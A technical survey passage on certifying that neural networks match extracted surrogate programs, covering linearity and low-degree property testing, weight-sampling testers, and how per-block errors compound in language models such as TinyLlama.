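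If there is no P yet, the auditor can extract it from N. Let eᵢ be the string with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere. For a linear function L, L(x) + L(x + eᵢ) is 1 exactly when position i belongs to the parity. The auditor draws one random x and queries N at x and at x + e₁, x + e₂, ..., x + e₂₀. Each of these 21 inputs is uniformly random, so the chance that N disagrees with the nearby linear function on any of them is at most 21/1,024, or about 2%. If N agrees with it on all 21, the answers give the correct set of positions. For a network this close to linear, 21 queries are enough to extract the program, and nearly all the work is in establishing that the network is close to linear.

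This procedure requires the auditor to choose the inputs. An auditor who has only N's answers to random inputs needs on the order of n + 1/ε samples, as Arora, Kelman and Meir explain. The first n or so determine a candidate parity, and the rest test it. The extra samples are negligible for 20 bits, but for a million bits they would make up most of the total.

### When the network is known to be a polynomial

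Five comparisons are enough to tell parities apart because different parities disagree often. Polynomials have a weaker form of this property. A polynomial over bits is a sum of products of input bits, such as x₁ + x₂x₃, and its degree is the number of bits in its largest product. Two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree on at least a 2⁻ᵈ fraction of all inputs.

To prove this, we add the two polynomials to get p, a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d that equals 1 exactly where they disagree. Fixing the first input bit, x₁, at 0 and then at 1 splits the inputs into two halves. If p is nonzero on both halves, we can apply the claim, with one fewer variable, to each half. If p vanishes on one half, it must be x₁ or (x₁ + 1) multiplied by a polynomial of degree at most d − 1 in the other variables. That polynomial equals 1 on at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ of the other half, which is 2⁻ᵈ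 of the whole. Repeating the argument for each variable completes the proof.

An auditor who knows that N and P both have degree at most d therefore needs only enough samples to detect a disagreement rate of 2⁻ᵈ.

| Maximum degree | Smallest possible disagreement rate | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 23 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

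If N and P agree on every sample, the auditor can conclude with the stated confidence that they agree on every input, which is much stronger than a limit on the disagreement rate. The extra strength comes entirely from the assumption about the degree, which rules out rare disagreements.

The last row contains the number from the 20-bit example because N in that example equals P + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. This degree-10 polynomial differs from P on exactly 1/1,024 of inputs, the smallest disagreement rate the theorem allows.

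Different polynomials disagree more often when each variable has more possible values. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero with probability at most d/|S| when we draw each variable uniformly from a finite set S of field elements. In arithmetic modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at a random input with probability less than 1 in 20 million. This makes it practical to check whether two complicated formulas represent the same polynomial without expanding either.

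The result is even stronger over the real numbers. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* that the points where a nonzero polynomial equals zero have total probability zero under a Gaussian distribution. With exact arithmetic, comparing two real polynomials at one random point from that distribution would therefore establish that they are identical. Arora and colleagues also show that 2k + 1 exact queries decide whether a real polynomial has at most k terms, with no margin of tolerance and zero probability of error.

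Trained networks rarely come with such a guarantee. Every function of 20 bits is a polynomial of degree at most 20, but two polynomials of that degree can agree on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs. For real inputs, many networks use ReLU, the function max(0, x), which is not a polynomial. A unit that computes max(0, x − 4) outputs zero on 99.997% of draws from a standard normal distribution and grows with x on the rest, so two ReLU networks can match on nearly every sample and still differ. A network whose only nonlinear operation is squaring is a polynomial, but its degree can double with every layer.

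We could try to test the degree instead of assuming it. Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes*, analyse a generalisation of the BLR test to degree d. The test picks a random input and d + 1 random shifts, then adds up N's outputs at the 2ᵈ⁺¹ inputs reached by applying every subset of the shifts. The total is always 0 for a polynomial of degree at most d, so the test rejects N if the total is anything else. They prove that if N's distance from every such polynomial exceeds a constant multiple of 2⁻ᵈ, a single round rejects with at least a fixed probability that doesn't depend on d.

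In the 20-bit example, a test for degree 10 uses 2,048 queries per round and never rejects N, because N, including its trigger, has degree 10. A test for a broader class applies to more programs, but more kinds of fault also fall inside that class.

### Networks with real inputs and outputs

Most networks compute with real numbers, for which the BLR argument fails. The argument requires x, y and x + y to have the same distribution, but no uniform distribution exists over all real vectors. With Gaussian inputs, x + y is more spread out than x.

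Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on ℝⁿ*, found a way around this. Their tester first draws Gaussian vectors and checks a few identities, such as f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y), a constant number of times. It then draws points p from the distribution D that matters to the auditor. For each one it finds a whole number k such that p/k lies within 1/50 of the origin, draws a Gaussian vector x and computes

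k · (f(p/k − x) + f(x)).

If f is linear, this equals f(p), so the test can reject f if the two differ. Dividing p by k makes the shift so small that p/k − x has almost the same distribution as x, so the original argument applies again.

The tester accepts every linear function and rejects, with probability at least 2/3, any function that disagrees with every linear function on more than a fraction ε of D. It uses on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) queries, regardless of the number of input variables, n. The auditor does not need to know D but must be able to sample from it and to query f at Gaussian points too. Fleming and Yoshida also assume that f is continuous, because some discontinuous functions satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) everywhere without being linear. ReLU networks are continuous. The tester must be free to choose its queries, since Fleming and Yoshida prove that a tester limited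 to randomly sampled points needs a number of samples at least proportional to n.

The factor of log(1/ε) arises because Fleming and Yoshida compute the expression above for several random x at each p, to be almost sure of getting the right value. Arora, Kelman and Meir noticed that one x is enough. The value may be wrong nearly half the time, but the tester still rejects at least half the time when p exposes a fault, and errors elsewhere never cause it to reject a linear function. This reduces the number of queries to the order of 1/ε, which is optimal up to a constant. Their proof uses 4/ε comparisons of three queries each. At a tolerance of 1/1,024, that is 12,288 queries, plus a fixed number for the opening identities. Comparing N with a known P at the same confidence of 2/3 takes 1,125 queries.

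*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to polynomials of degree d. The test evaluates f at evenly spaced points along random lines and checks that a weighted sum of the values is zero. For d = 1, the sum is f(p) − 2f(p + q) + f(p + 2q). The test assumes that f is bounded in some ball around the origin and uses on the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) queries. The 2024 improvement removes the logarithm here too.

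All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic. On a computer, f(x) + f(y) and f(x + y) often differ in the last digit even when f is linear, so an exact test would reject nearly every network. The approximate versions accept f if it is within α of a suitable function everywhere, and reject it if it differs from every such function by more than some larger β on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For additivity, the ratio of β to α is on the order of R·n^1.5, where R is the radius of a ball that contains nearly all of D. With 100 standard Gaussian inputs and a tolerance of 4%, R is 20 and the ratio is 20,000 times an unspecified constant. If rounding errors are around one in a million, the test can certify outputs to within a few hundredths at best, unless that constant is small.

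For polynomials of higher degree, the ratio is far worse, at 2^((2n)^O(d)) × Rᵈ. Even if the exponent of 2 were only 2n, that factor would be about a trillion for 20 inputs. These tests look impractical because each answer must be so precise, even though the number of queries seems manageable.

*Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* shows that the required precision depends heavily on the class of functions being tested. To test whether f is a weighted sum of at most k of its n inputs, the rounding error must be below roughly the smallest nonzero weight divided by (nk)². For 20 inputs and k = 5, this limit is one ten-thousandth of the smallest weight, which is within the precision of ordinary hardware if the weights are of similar size. To test whether f is a low-degree polynomial with at most k terms, the theorem requires an error below 1/2^(2ⁿ). With 20 inputs, each answer would have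 to be accurate to more than a million binary places.

The 2026 testers measure distance by the average size of the difference instead of the disagreement rate. This suits numerical outputs because a function that is off by a billionth everywhere has a disagreement rate of 100%. But rare, enormous errors can dominate an average. If we replace a linear function's values in a tiny random region with A and −A, we can make the average difference as large as we like by increasing A, while a limited number of queries will almost certainly miss the region. Arora and colleagues therefore assume a bound on how large the function can get. An auditor could derive such a bound from a network's weights, but would have to state it in the certificate.

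### Which extracted programs have a structure test

Integer addition is linear because if you add two input pairs together, the output is the sum of their separate outputs. A known structure test therefore applies to the adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted. Devadas and Rubinfeld extend their method to functions of several integers and give x + y as an example. The auditor has to know the correct output for each unit vector, which is trivial for addition. A program that sums the last five numbers in a list is linear for the same reason.

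*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives the most extensive list of testable classes for programs on bits. In the query counts below, O(·) omits constant factors and Õ(·) also omits logarithmic ones.

| Form of program | Queries |
|---|---|
| Parity of at most k bits | O(k log k + 1/ε) |
| Any function of at most k bits | O(k·2ᵏ + 1/ε) |
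| Polynomial of constant degree with at most s terms | Õ(s) + O(1/ε) |

None of these query counts depends on n, the total number of input bits. The method divides the input positions into random blocks, finds the blocks that affect the output and treats each as a single variable. It then tests the resulting, much smaller function and checks that it agrees with the original. When the tolerance is small enough, the term 1/ε dominates and the form of the program hardly affects the number of queries. In the 20-bit example, a test for functions of at most five bits has k·2ᵏ = 160, which is small next to 1,024. The formula does not help for functions that depend on all 20 bits, because k·2ᵏ is then twenty times the size of the domain.

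Bshouty and Haddad also cover small decision trees, branching programs, logical formulas and Boolean circuits. For these classes, the tester learns the reduced function exactly from queries, and its running time can be exponential in the number of relevant bits. Testing whether N has a small decision tree therefore involves much the same work as extracting one. The results apply only to yes-or-no inputs drawn uniformly at random, so they don't directly cover a loan-scoring tree that splits on income and debt.

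They also point out that a tester for one class does not automatically work for a smaller or larger class. For example, a test for functions of five bits can't test for parities of five bits, because it also accepts every other function of five bits. Each form of program therefore needs its own analysis.

Restricting the inputs can cause problems even for parity. Suppose that only 20-bit strings with exactly ten 1s are valid. If x and y are two random strings of this kind, x + y has ten 1s only 34% of the time, so most BLR rounds would query N on an invalid input. Earlier work solved this with a four-query test, and *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) extends the BLR guarantee to such strings. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) considers bits that are more likely to take one value than the other. It shows that, under suitable conditions, functions that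 pass only slightly more often than chance have some correlation with a linear function, which is a much weaker guarantee than agreement on 99.9% of inputs.

Most programs that process text have no comparable test. For example, there is no obvious way to combine two prompts into a third whose correct closing quotation mark follows from those of the first two. Bshouty and Haddad's results also don't cover a Python loop or a finite automaton that reads strings of any length, unless its output depends on only a few positions or has some other simple form.

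An auditor can still check relations that hold for a particular task. Shuffling the characters of a string does not change which one is most frequent, so a network that finds the most frequent character should give the same answer before and after. A violation proves that the network departs from the rule, but passing gives no soundness guarantee like BLR's, because a network that always answers "a" also passes every time.

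A black-box test might establish that N is close to some circuit of a given size, but an auditor studying circuits in the interpretability sense usually wants to check a claim about one specific subgraph, with its own components and connections. Property testers that examine a circuit's structure are rare. Czumaj and Sohler, whose testers read a network's weights, knew of no earlier property-testing work on basic logical or arithmetic circuits.

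## Sampling the network's weights instead of its inputs

An auditor with white-box access can learn about N without running it, by reading a few of its weights at random. This takes far less work than one run of a large network. Czumaj and Sohler worked out what an auditor can establish from such a sample about the function the network computes. In their model, each query reads one weight.

### Counting edits to the weights

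The basic network has n input bits, one hidden layer of m nodes and a single output. Each hidden node multiplies every input by a weight between −1 and 1, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output node adds up the hidden values, also weighted between −1 and 1, and the network outputs 1 if this total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are no constant terms, so the all-zero input always gives 0.

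A network is (ε, δ)-close to computing a function f if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can produce a network that disagrees with f on at most a fraction δ of uniformly random inputs. Otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. For example, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden nodes, ε = 1% allows changes to up to 10,000 of the million first-layer weights and 10 of the 1,000 output weights.

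The tester must accept every network that computes f exactly and reject every network that is (ε, δ)-far from computing f, each with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject a network that doesn't compute f exactly but is close to one that nearly does.

### Testing whether a network always outputs 0

Exact verification is NP-hard even for the simplest target, the function that is 0 on every input (the surrogate "return 0"), so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Czumaj and Sohler prove this by turning another NP-hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers with an even total W can be split into two groups with equal sums. Their network has three hidden nodes, one input bit for each number and one extra bit. When the extra bit is 1 and the numbers whose bits are 1 add up to S, the output total is 1/W − |S/W − 1/2|. This is positive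 only if S is half of W, so the network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the numbers can be split equally.

Their tester for the same function works as follows:

1. Choose s inputs and t hidden nodes at random, and read the weights that connect them to each other and to the output.
2. Multiply the output total of this small network by nm/(st), which puts it on the scale of the full network.
3. Subtract εnm/16, a bias that allows for sampling error.
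4. Try every setting of the s inputs. Reject N if any of them gives a positive result, and accept it otherwise.

This catches a far network because at least one input must bring such a network's output total above εnm/8. Suppose no input to N did. One could then choose εm hidden nodes with positive output weights, change those weights to −1, and set all the weights into those nodes to 1. (If there are too few such nodes, changing their output weights to 0 is enough.) Each chosen node now subtracts the number of 1s in the input, which is more than n/4 for all but a fraction e^(−n/16) of inputs. The edits therefore lower the total by at least εnm/8 on nearly every input, and N outputs 0 there, which means the original N was close, not far.

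That is a fixed fraction of nm, the largest total possible, and a random sample can detect it for the same reason that an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one. Because every weight is between −1 and 1, no single connection can dominate the total. For any given input, the rescaled total is very likely within εnm/16 of the true total, so the bad input still gives a positive result after the subtraction.

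The tester must also accept a network that always outputs 0. Each setting of the sampled inputs gives a real input to N when all the other bits are set to 0, and N's total on that input is not positive. There are 2ˢ such inputs, however large n is. Estimating the totals for all of them at once, to within the bias, takes far more than s hidden nodes, but about 355·s/ε² are enough, which doesn't depend on n or m either.

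The number of queries is therefore O(ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶), where λ is the permitted chance of error. It doesn't depend on n or m. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the output total in the puzzle network is at most 1/W above zero, and the tester ignores totals that small.

The theorem requires δ to be at least e^(−n/16). For 20 input bits, that is 0.287, so the guarantee would allow disagreement on more than a quarter of inputs. A network needs at least 111 input bits for δ to be as low as 1/1,024, the disagreement rate in the 20-bit example.

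The constants are also enormous. With ε = 0.1 and a one-in-three chance of error, the published formulas require sampling 357 million inputs and 37 trillion hidden nodes, or about 10²² weights. Czumaj and Sohler didn't try to optimise these numbers, but even the smaller samples that would satisfy the conditions in their proof contain about 10¹⁸ weights. On any existing network, the tester would read every weight. Step 4 would then have to search every setting of the inputs, which takes exponential time if done directly. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2025) began a systematic study of how the number of queries relates to running time, which earlier work on property testing had largely neglected.

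### Cases that are easy for one method and hard for the other

Czumaj and Sohler call running the network on random inputs the vanilla tester, and they construct a network on which it fails. A small version has one group of 100 inputs and another of 200. Each 1 in the first group adds 100 to the output total and each 1 in the second subtracts 200, so the network outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second. A random input has about 50 ones in the first group and 100 in the second, so fewer than one in 10²³ random inputs produces a 1. But if the first group is all 1s and the second all 0s, the total is 10,000. In larger versions, the number of samples the vanilla tester needs grows exponentially with n, while the weight tester's sample stays the same size. The weight tester rejects the network because removing these large totals would take too many edits.

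Whether this verdict is right depends on which inputs the certificate covers. A surrogate that always returns 0 matches this network very closely on uniformly random inputs, but not on every input.

The weight tester also assumes that inputs are uniformly random. In a distribution-free version, δ is defined with respect to an unknown distribution D, and the tester may look up individual bits of samples from D. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every such tester for the 0-function needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries, for every constant k above 1, so the number of queries cannot be independent of the network's size.

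For k = 2, the proof uses two families of random networks. In both, half of the hidden nodes raise the output total and half lower it, and all first-layer weights are 1 or −1. The nodes that lower the total have slightly more incoming weights of 1, so a network from the first family, whose weights are independent, almost certainly outputs 0 on every input. In the second family, the inputs are secretly paired, and both members of a pair have the same weight into each node that raises the total. When both are on, such a node receives 2 or −2 with equal probability and passes on 1 on average, compared with 1/2 if the weights were independent. This increase is enough to make the total positive. D produces only inputs in which exactly one pair is on.

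The weights the tester reads look the same in either family until it has read both members of some pair. Finding a pair by chance takes about √n queries, as in the birthday paradox. Reading samples from D bit by bit doesn't help much, since only two of each sample's n bits are 1.

This lower bound depends heavily on the restriction to single bits. An auditor who read one whole sample would see a pair immediately. The paired network also almost certainly outputs 1 on every input that D produces, so random comparison would expose it with a single sample from D. Weight sampling fails on this network but works on the one with groups of 100 and 200, where random comparison fails.

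### Never rejecting a network that is right

The tester above can occasionally reject a network that always outputs 0. Czumaj and Sohler prove that a tester that never makes this mistake (one with one-sided error) must read many more weights, a number proportional to m. After reading at most m/4 weights, a tester can't rule out that the network outputs 0 everywhere, because the unread weights could always be set to outweigh the ones it has read.

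They also give a tester that nearly achieves this bound. It samples input nodes and reads the connections from each sampled node to every hidden node, so each rejection provides an actual input on which N outputs 1. For a network with a million input nodes and 1,000 hidden nodes, with ε = 0.1 and a one-in-three chance of failing to reject a far network, it reads about 111 million of the billion weights.

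An auditor can get much the same protection from the original tester by running N once after a rejection, on the setting that caused the rejection with all the unsampled bits set to 0. The error bound that makes the tester accept good networks also implies that N very probably outputs 1 on this input. If it does, the auditor has a counterexample that anyone can check.

### A close network can compute a different function

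A pass is weaker evidence of a match than it appears. For example, a network might have 20 input nodes and 1,000 hidden nodes, with every weight set to 0 except those of one hidden node, which has a weight of 1 from every input node and a weight of 1 to the output. This network computes the OR function, so it outputs 1 whenever the input contains at least one 1. The surrogate "return 0" disagrees with it on 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

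Changing that one output weight from 1 to 0 makes the network output 0 everywhere, yet it alters only one of the network's 21,000 weights and 0.1% of those in the output layer. With ε = 0.1, the tester's bias is 125, while the output total never exceeds 20. So the tester always accepts the network, even after reading all of it, although the surrogate is wrong on all inputs but one.

Choosing a smaller ε doesn't restore the guarantee. The theorem applies only if ε is greater than 1/m. Any such ε allows an editor to change at least one output weight, so the theorem never requires the tester to reject this network.

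Extracted mechanisms often depend on only a few weights. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks has nine edges. The theorem doesn't cover their transformer, but an allowance of even 0.1% of a large model's weights would be more than enough to delete all nine edges. A distance that counts edits is therefore least informative about behaviour that depends on a few weights, the kind that program extraction handles best.

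Czumaj and Sohler also prove, more generally, that every network with one hidden layer and one output is (ε, δ)-close to the 0-function or to the OR-function if ε is at least 1/m and at least 2√(ln(2/δ)/n). Changing one input bit moves the output total by at most m, so on random inputs the total usually stays within a few multiples of m√n of its average. Editing εm hidden nodes can shift the average by εnm/2, which is larger than these fluctuations when n is large. The edits raise the average if it is positive and lower it otherwise, until the network outputs 1 or 0, respectively, on almost all inputs.

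For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.001, changing 5.6% of the weights in each layer is enough. For a million inputs, 0.56% is enough.

Some properties, such as monotonicity, therefore have a tester that accepts every network without reading any weights. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Both the 0-function and the OR-function are monotone, so at these values of ε every network is close to a monotone one. A bank could not use this test to find out whether a good payment record could ever hurt an applicant. Czumaj and Sohler point out that property testing has other cases like this, since a few changes can make any large graph either connected or disconnected. Their test for the 0-function is not trivial, because some networks, such as large versions of the one with two groups of inputs, are far from computing that function.

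### More layers and more outputs

The method extends to networks with a fixed number of hidden layers. It also extends to networks with several outputs if the target gives the same pattern of outputs for every nonzero input. The tester then samples some of the outputs and tests each separately. The number of queries still doesn't depend on the network's size, but it rises very quickly as ε falls. The table omits constants and logarithms.

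| Hidden layers | Outputs | Queries | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 1/ε⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 1 | Several | 1/ε¹³ | 10¹³ |
| 2 | One | 1/ε¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | Several | 1/ε³³ | 10³³ |

The layers must also be very wide. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and two hidden layers as wide as the input, the theorem requires more than 13 billion nodes in each layer.

### Testing against an actual surrogate

Few people would extract a program that always returns 0. The closest result to a comparison with a program someone might actually extract is a test of whether N outputs 1 whenever P does. For a loan-scoring network, this could mean that N refuses every applicant whom P's rules refuse. The test draws random inputs, runs P on each and estimates N's output total from a sampled part of the network. It rejects N if P outputs 1 on any input for which the estimate is clearly negative. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and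 95% confidence, the test requires 7,378 inputs and about 930 billion weights, which is still impractical, but it doesn't require an exponential search.

The test does not cover inputs on which P outputs 0. A network that refuses everyone passes the test, and many networks that wrongly approve some applicants may pass too. If P outputs 0 on the all-zero input, the OR-function has the property being tested, so every network with a positive average total is close to having it once n is large enough.

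To test full equality, an auditor could write P as a network too and combine it with N. Czumaj and Sohler note that two functions f and g are equal exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is 0 on every input. But the last hidden layer of this combined network has only two nodes, and their theorem for networks with several layers requires every layer to have more than 1/ε nodes, which is more than two because ε is below 1/2. The auditor would have to pad that layer with copies before the theorem could apply, and the result would still be measured in edits to the combined network instead of disagreements between N and P.

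The surrogate in the 20-bit example depends on only five of its inputs. Czumaj and Sohler leave open how many weight queries it takes to test for functions of a few inputs, or even for functions that copy a single input bit. They also leave open tolerant testing, which must accept networks that nearly compute the target. Fischer and Fortnow, in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed two properties of Boolean functions that can be tested with a constant number of queries but can't be tolerantly tested with any constant number. So an efficient test for exact matches doesn't guarantee an efficient test for the near-matches that extraction usually produces.

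## Checking each step and adding up the errors

A transformer passes its input through a stack of blocks, and a recurrent network applies the same step repeatedly. If the surrogate has corresponding stages, an auditor with white-box access can compare N and P one stage at a time. If every stage matches exactly, so do the final outputs. In practice the stages match only approximately, or only on most inputs, so the auditor has to work out how the discrepancies add up. How they add up depends on whether the stages pass on continuous values, such as activations, or discrete ones, such as the carry in an addition.

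### How a small error grows

Suppose N consists of n blocks, N₁ to Nₙ, and P has a surrogate for each, P₁ to Pₙ. For a given input, let xᵢ be N's activations after i blocks and yᵢ the corresponding values in P. The two can differ because Pᵢ is an imperfect copy of Nᵢ, and also because earlier errors have already altered the input to Pᵢ. We can separate these causes by asking what Pᵢ would have done with N's own activations:

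yᵢ − xᵢ = [Pᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − Pᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)] + [Pᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − Nᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)]

The second bracket is the block's own error. Suppose its size is at most εᵢ. The first bracket is the inherited error after it has passed through the block. To limit it, we need to know how much the block can magnify a difference. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. If Pᵢ is Lᵢ-Lipschitz and dᵢ is the distance between xᵢ and yᵢ, then

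dᵢ ≤ Lᵢ · dᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ.

Both start from the same input, so d₀ is 0. After three blocks the limit is ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁, and after n blocks it is

dₙ ≤ Σ εᵢ · (Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Lₙ), summing over i from 1 to n.

If no block magnifies differences, the errors add up. Otherwise the early errors can dominate, because they pass through the most blocks. For example, suppose each of ten blocks doubles a number, and each surrogate block doubles it and adds 0.001. The final difference is 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 1.023, over a thousand times the error of a single block. The formula gives exactly this value, so the errors and Lipschitz constants alone can't give a better bound.

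The derivation uses the block errors only at activations that N itself produces, which the auditor can record by running N. The Lipschitz constants are those of the surrogate, which should be easier to analyse than N. If N chooses the output with the highest score, the surrogate makes the same choice whenever that score exceeds every other by more than 2E, because each score differs by at most E between the two.

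### The bound for a real language model

In *BlockCert*, published in November 2025, Sandro Andric proved a version of this theorem in the proof checker Lean and applied it to language models. Andric extracted blocks from GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B. The most detailed results are for TinyLlama, which has 22 blocks. Its default test set was four short English prompts totaling 90 tokens. A stress set of ten prompts, totaling 251 tokens, included legal contracts, poetry, code and text in several languages.

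For each token, Andric fed the recorded activations to the surrogate block and measured the distance between its output and the original block's. A block typically qualified for a certificate if this error was below a small threshold, such as 0.01, on at least 94% of tokens, and if at least 90% of the model's loss fell on tokens whose loss barely changed when the surrogate replaced the original block.

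For five of the blocks, Andric also calculated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

| TinyLlama block | Listed error | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 |

We can estimate the bound for the whole model by giving all 22 blocks the lowest values in the table, an error of 0.002 and a Lipschitz constant of 160,000. The first block's error passes through 21 later blocks, which contributes

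0.002 × 160,000²¹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰⁶.

The other 21 terms add almost nothing to this. With the highest values in the table, the result is about 10¹²⁰. When Andric put surrogate blocks into the model together and ran it on the stress prompts, the largest error at any layer was 2.13.

No realistic improvement in the blocks would make this bound useful. To bring it down to 1, each block's error would have to be around 10⁻¹¹⁰, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. If each block's error were 0.01, a bound of 1 would require Lipschitz constants of at most about 1.125.

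Even the enormous number isn't guaranteed to hold for every input. The feed-forward part of each block's Lipschitz bound holds only for activations inside a ball of radius 1. The theorem also applies only if the error used for each block is its largest. The paper's table labels the listed errors as worst-case, but for at least two blocks they can't be maximums. In block 5, about one token in twenty had an error above 0.01, but the listed value is 0.0066. For block 15, the listed value matches the average error on the stress prompts. About 95% of those tokens had errors below 0.01, so at least one must have had an error of 0.3 or more to produce that average.

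Andric wrote the ten stress prompts by hand and describes the certificates as evidence about the traced prompts, with no guarantee for unseen inputs. Even if the ten prompts had been drawn at random from the inputs of interest, finding no large error on any of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of those inputs produce a large error.

### What the small block errors show

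The surrogate blocks in these experiments were copies. Andric transferred the original weights into a new format and ran them with a separate interpreter, without fitting, pruning or simplifying anything. According to *BlockCert*, the remaining errors come only from numerical differences between the two implementations. In GPT-2 small, the average error was about two ten-millionths.

This is useful as a test of the format and the interpreter. Anyone who receives the files can check their cryptographic hashes, replay the blocks and confirm the reported numbers. The small errors show that the replay is accurate, but not that anyone has found a simpler program inside the block, because the surrogate is as complicated as the original.

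The same applies to Andric's test of whether the certificates carry over to new prompts. Moving from the default prompts to the stress prompts raised block 0's average error from 0.00169 to 0.00176 and lowered block 15's from 0.0266 to 0.0238. All five blocks tested stayed above the coverage threshold. We should expect this from a copy, since the same weights give nearly the same results as the original on any prompt. A program fitted to a block's behaviour on four prompts could fail on a fifth.

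When Andric replayed TinyLlama with every block replaced, its perplexity on the stress prompts differed by 0.00006 from the original's, which was about 253. This comparison is more informative to a user than the composition bound, and it needs no Lipschitz constants. Anyone who can record N's activations on an input can also run P on that input and measure the final difference directly.

### Actual errors grow much less than the bound allows

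Andric also reduced the output of block 15's feed-forward layer in TinyLlama to a third of its normal size. This caused an error of 4.26 at block 15 and at most 42.23 at the end of the model. The error grew about tenfold over the last six blocks, or about 1.5 times per block. With a Lipschitz constant of 160,000, the theorem would allow it to grow by a factor of about 10³¹ over the same blocks.

Other models behave similarly. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) added small perturbations to the activations of six language models and measured how the relative error changed from layer to layer. In every model, the error shrank at more than half of the steps. The largest increase at a single step was by a factor of 2.05, in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. In four other models, the largest increase was by a factor of between 1.11 and 1.33, and in GPT-2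 Small the error shrank at every step.

A Lipschitz constant must cover the worst pair of activations and the worst direction of error. The product of the blocks' constants is a tight bound only if each block also sends its error in the direction that the next block magnifies most. Nothing in these measurements suggests that this happens on ordinary inputs.

Basu and colleagues instead put something close to the measured growth into the formula, using the ratio of the activations' size after each layer to their size before it. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, the product of these ratios stayed below 530, and the formula gave total errors of roughly 1 to 17. They warn that this is a diagnostic and not a worst-case guarantee. Differences between activations can grow even when their sizes stay the same. For example, a block that rotates its input by an angle that depends sharply on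 the input leaves every length unchanged, but it can send two nearly identical vectors in opposite directions.

Measurements made with small perturbations can also mislead when a surrogate's errors are larger. Basu and colleagues found that relative errors shrink throughout GPT-2 Small, but severely compressing just one of the model's 468 matrices, in the first layer, raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. An auditor relying on the earlier finding would have expected the later layers to shrink this error too.

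Another option is to train networks to have small Lipschitz constants. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 for the whole network. It predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. When they relaxed the constraint enough to match the baseline's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Small image classifiers lost much less accuracy. One with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as a conventionally trained one with a bound of 7,618.8, although both classified only about 45% of images correctly. The composition theorem may therefore be useful for small networks designed to be certified, but it is unlikely to work for existing language models.

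Tighter bounds are possible if the auditor considers only a small region around one input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate the whole stack of earlier layers by a single linear function at that input and add an allowance for the approximation error, instead of multiplying a separate bound for every layer. On a four-layer test model, an allowance estimated from samples was at most 1.33% of the allowance they could prove.

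For results about deeper layers, they use the sampled allowance with a safety factor. They call those results sound, but a sample can miss the worst point in the region, so the results are strong empirical evidence, not proof. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. The regions are also tiny, typically extending only 3–7% of the way to the nearest single-token change. The certificates concern which tokens an attention head attends to, so they don't show that a surrogate block matches the original.

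### Surrogates that simplify the blocks

The growth of errors is a practical problem when the surrogate is simpler than the network. A transcoder replaces a transformer's feed-forward layer and uses only a few active units at a time, so that people can interpret each unit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose units can write to several later layers and used them to replace the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model. The largest version's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a diverse set of prompts.

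The transcoders were trained on activations from the original model. In the replaced model, each transcoder receives activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders, and it was not trained on such inputs. A block's error may therefore be much larger in the replaced model than when an auditor measures it on the original model's activations.

Ameisen and colleagues also build a version for one prompt at a time, which adds back the exact error at each layer. Its output matches the original's exactly, but only because the missing part of the computation comes from the original. They test separately whether changing an internal value has the same effect on both.

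Some replacements match the original model more than 50% of the time. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, though the test used only 50 prompts for each stage of the task. This result is not directly comparable with the 50% match, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the easiest cases by excluding every prompt on which the original model was at least 80% confident.

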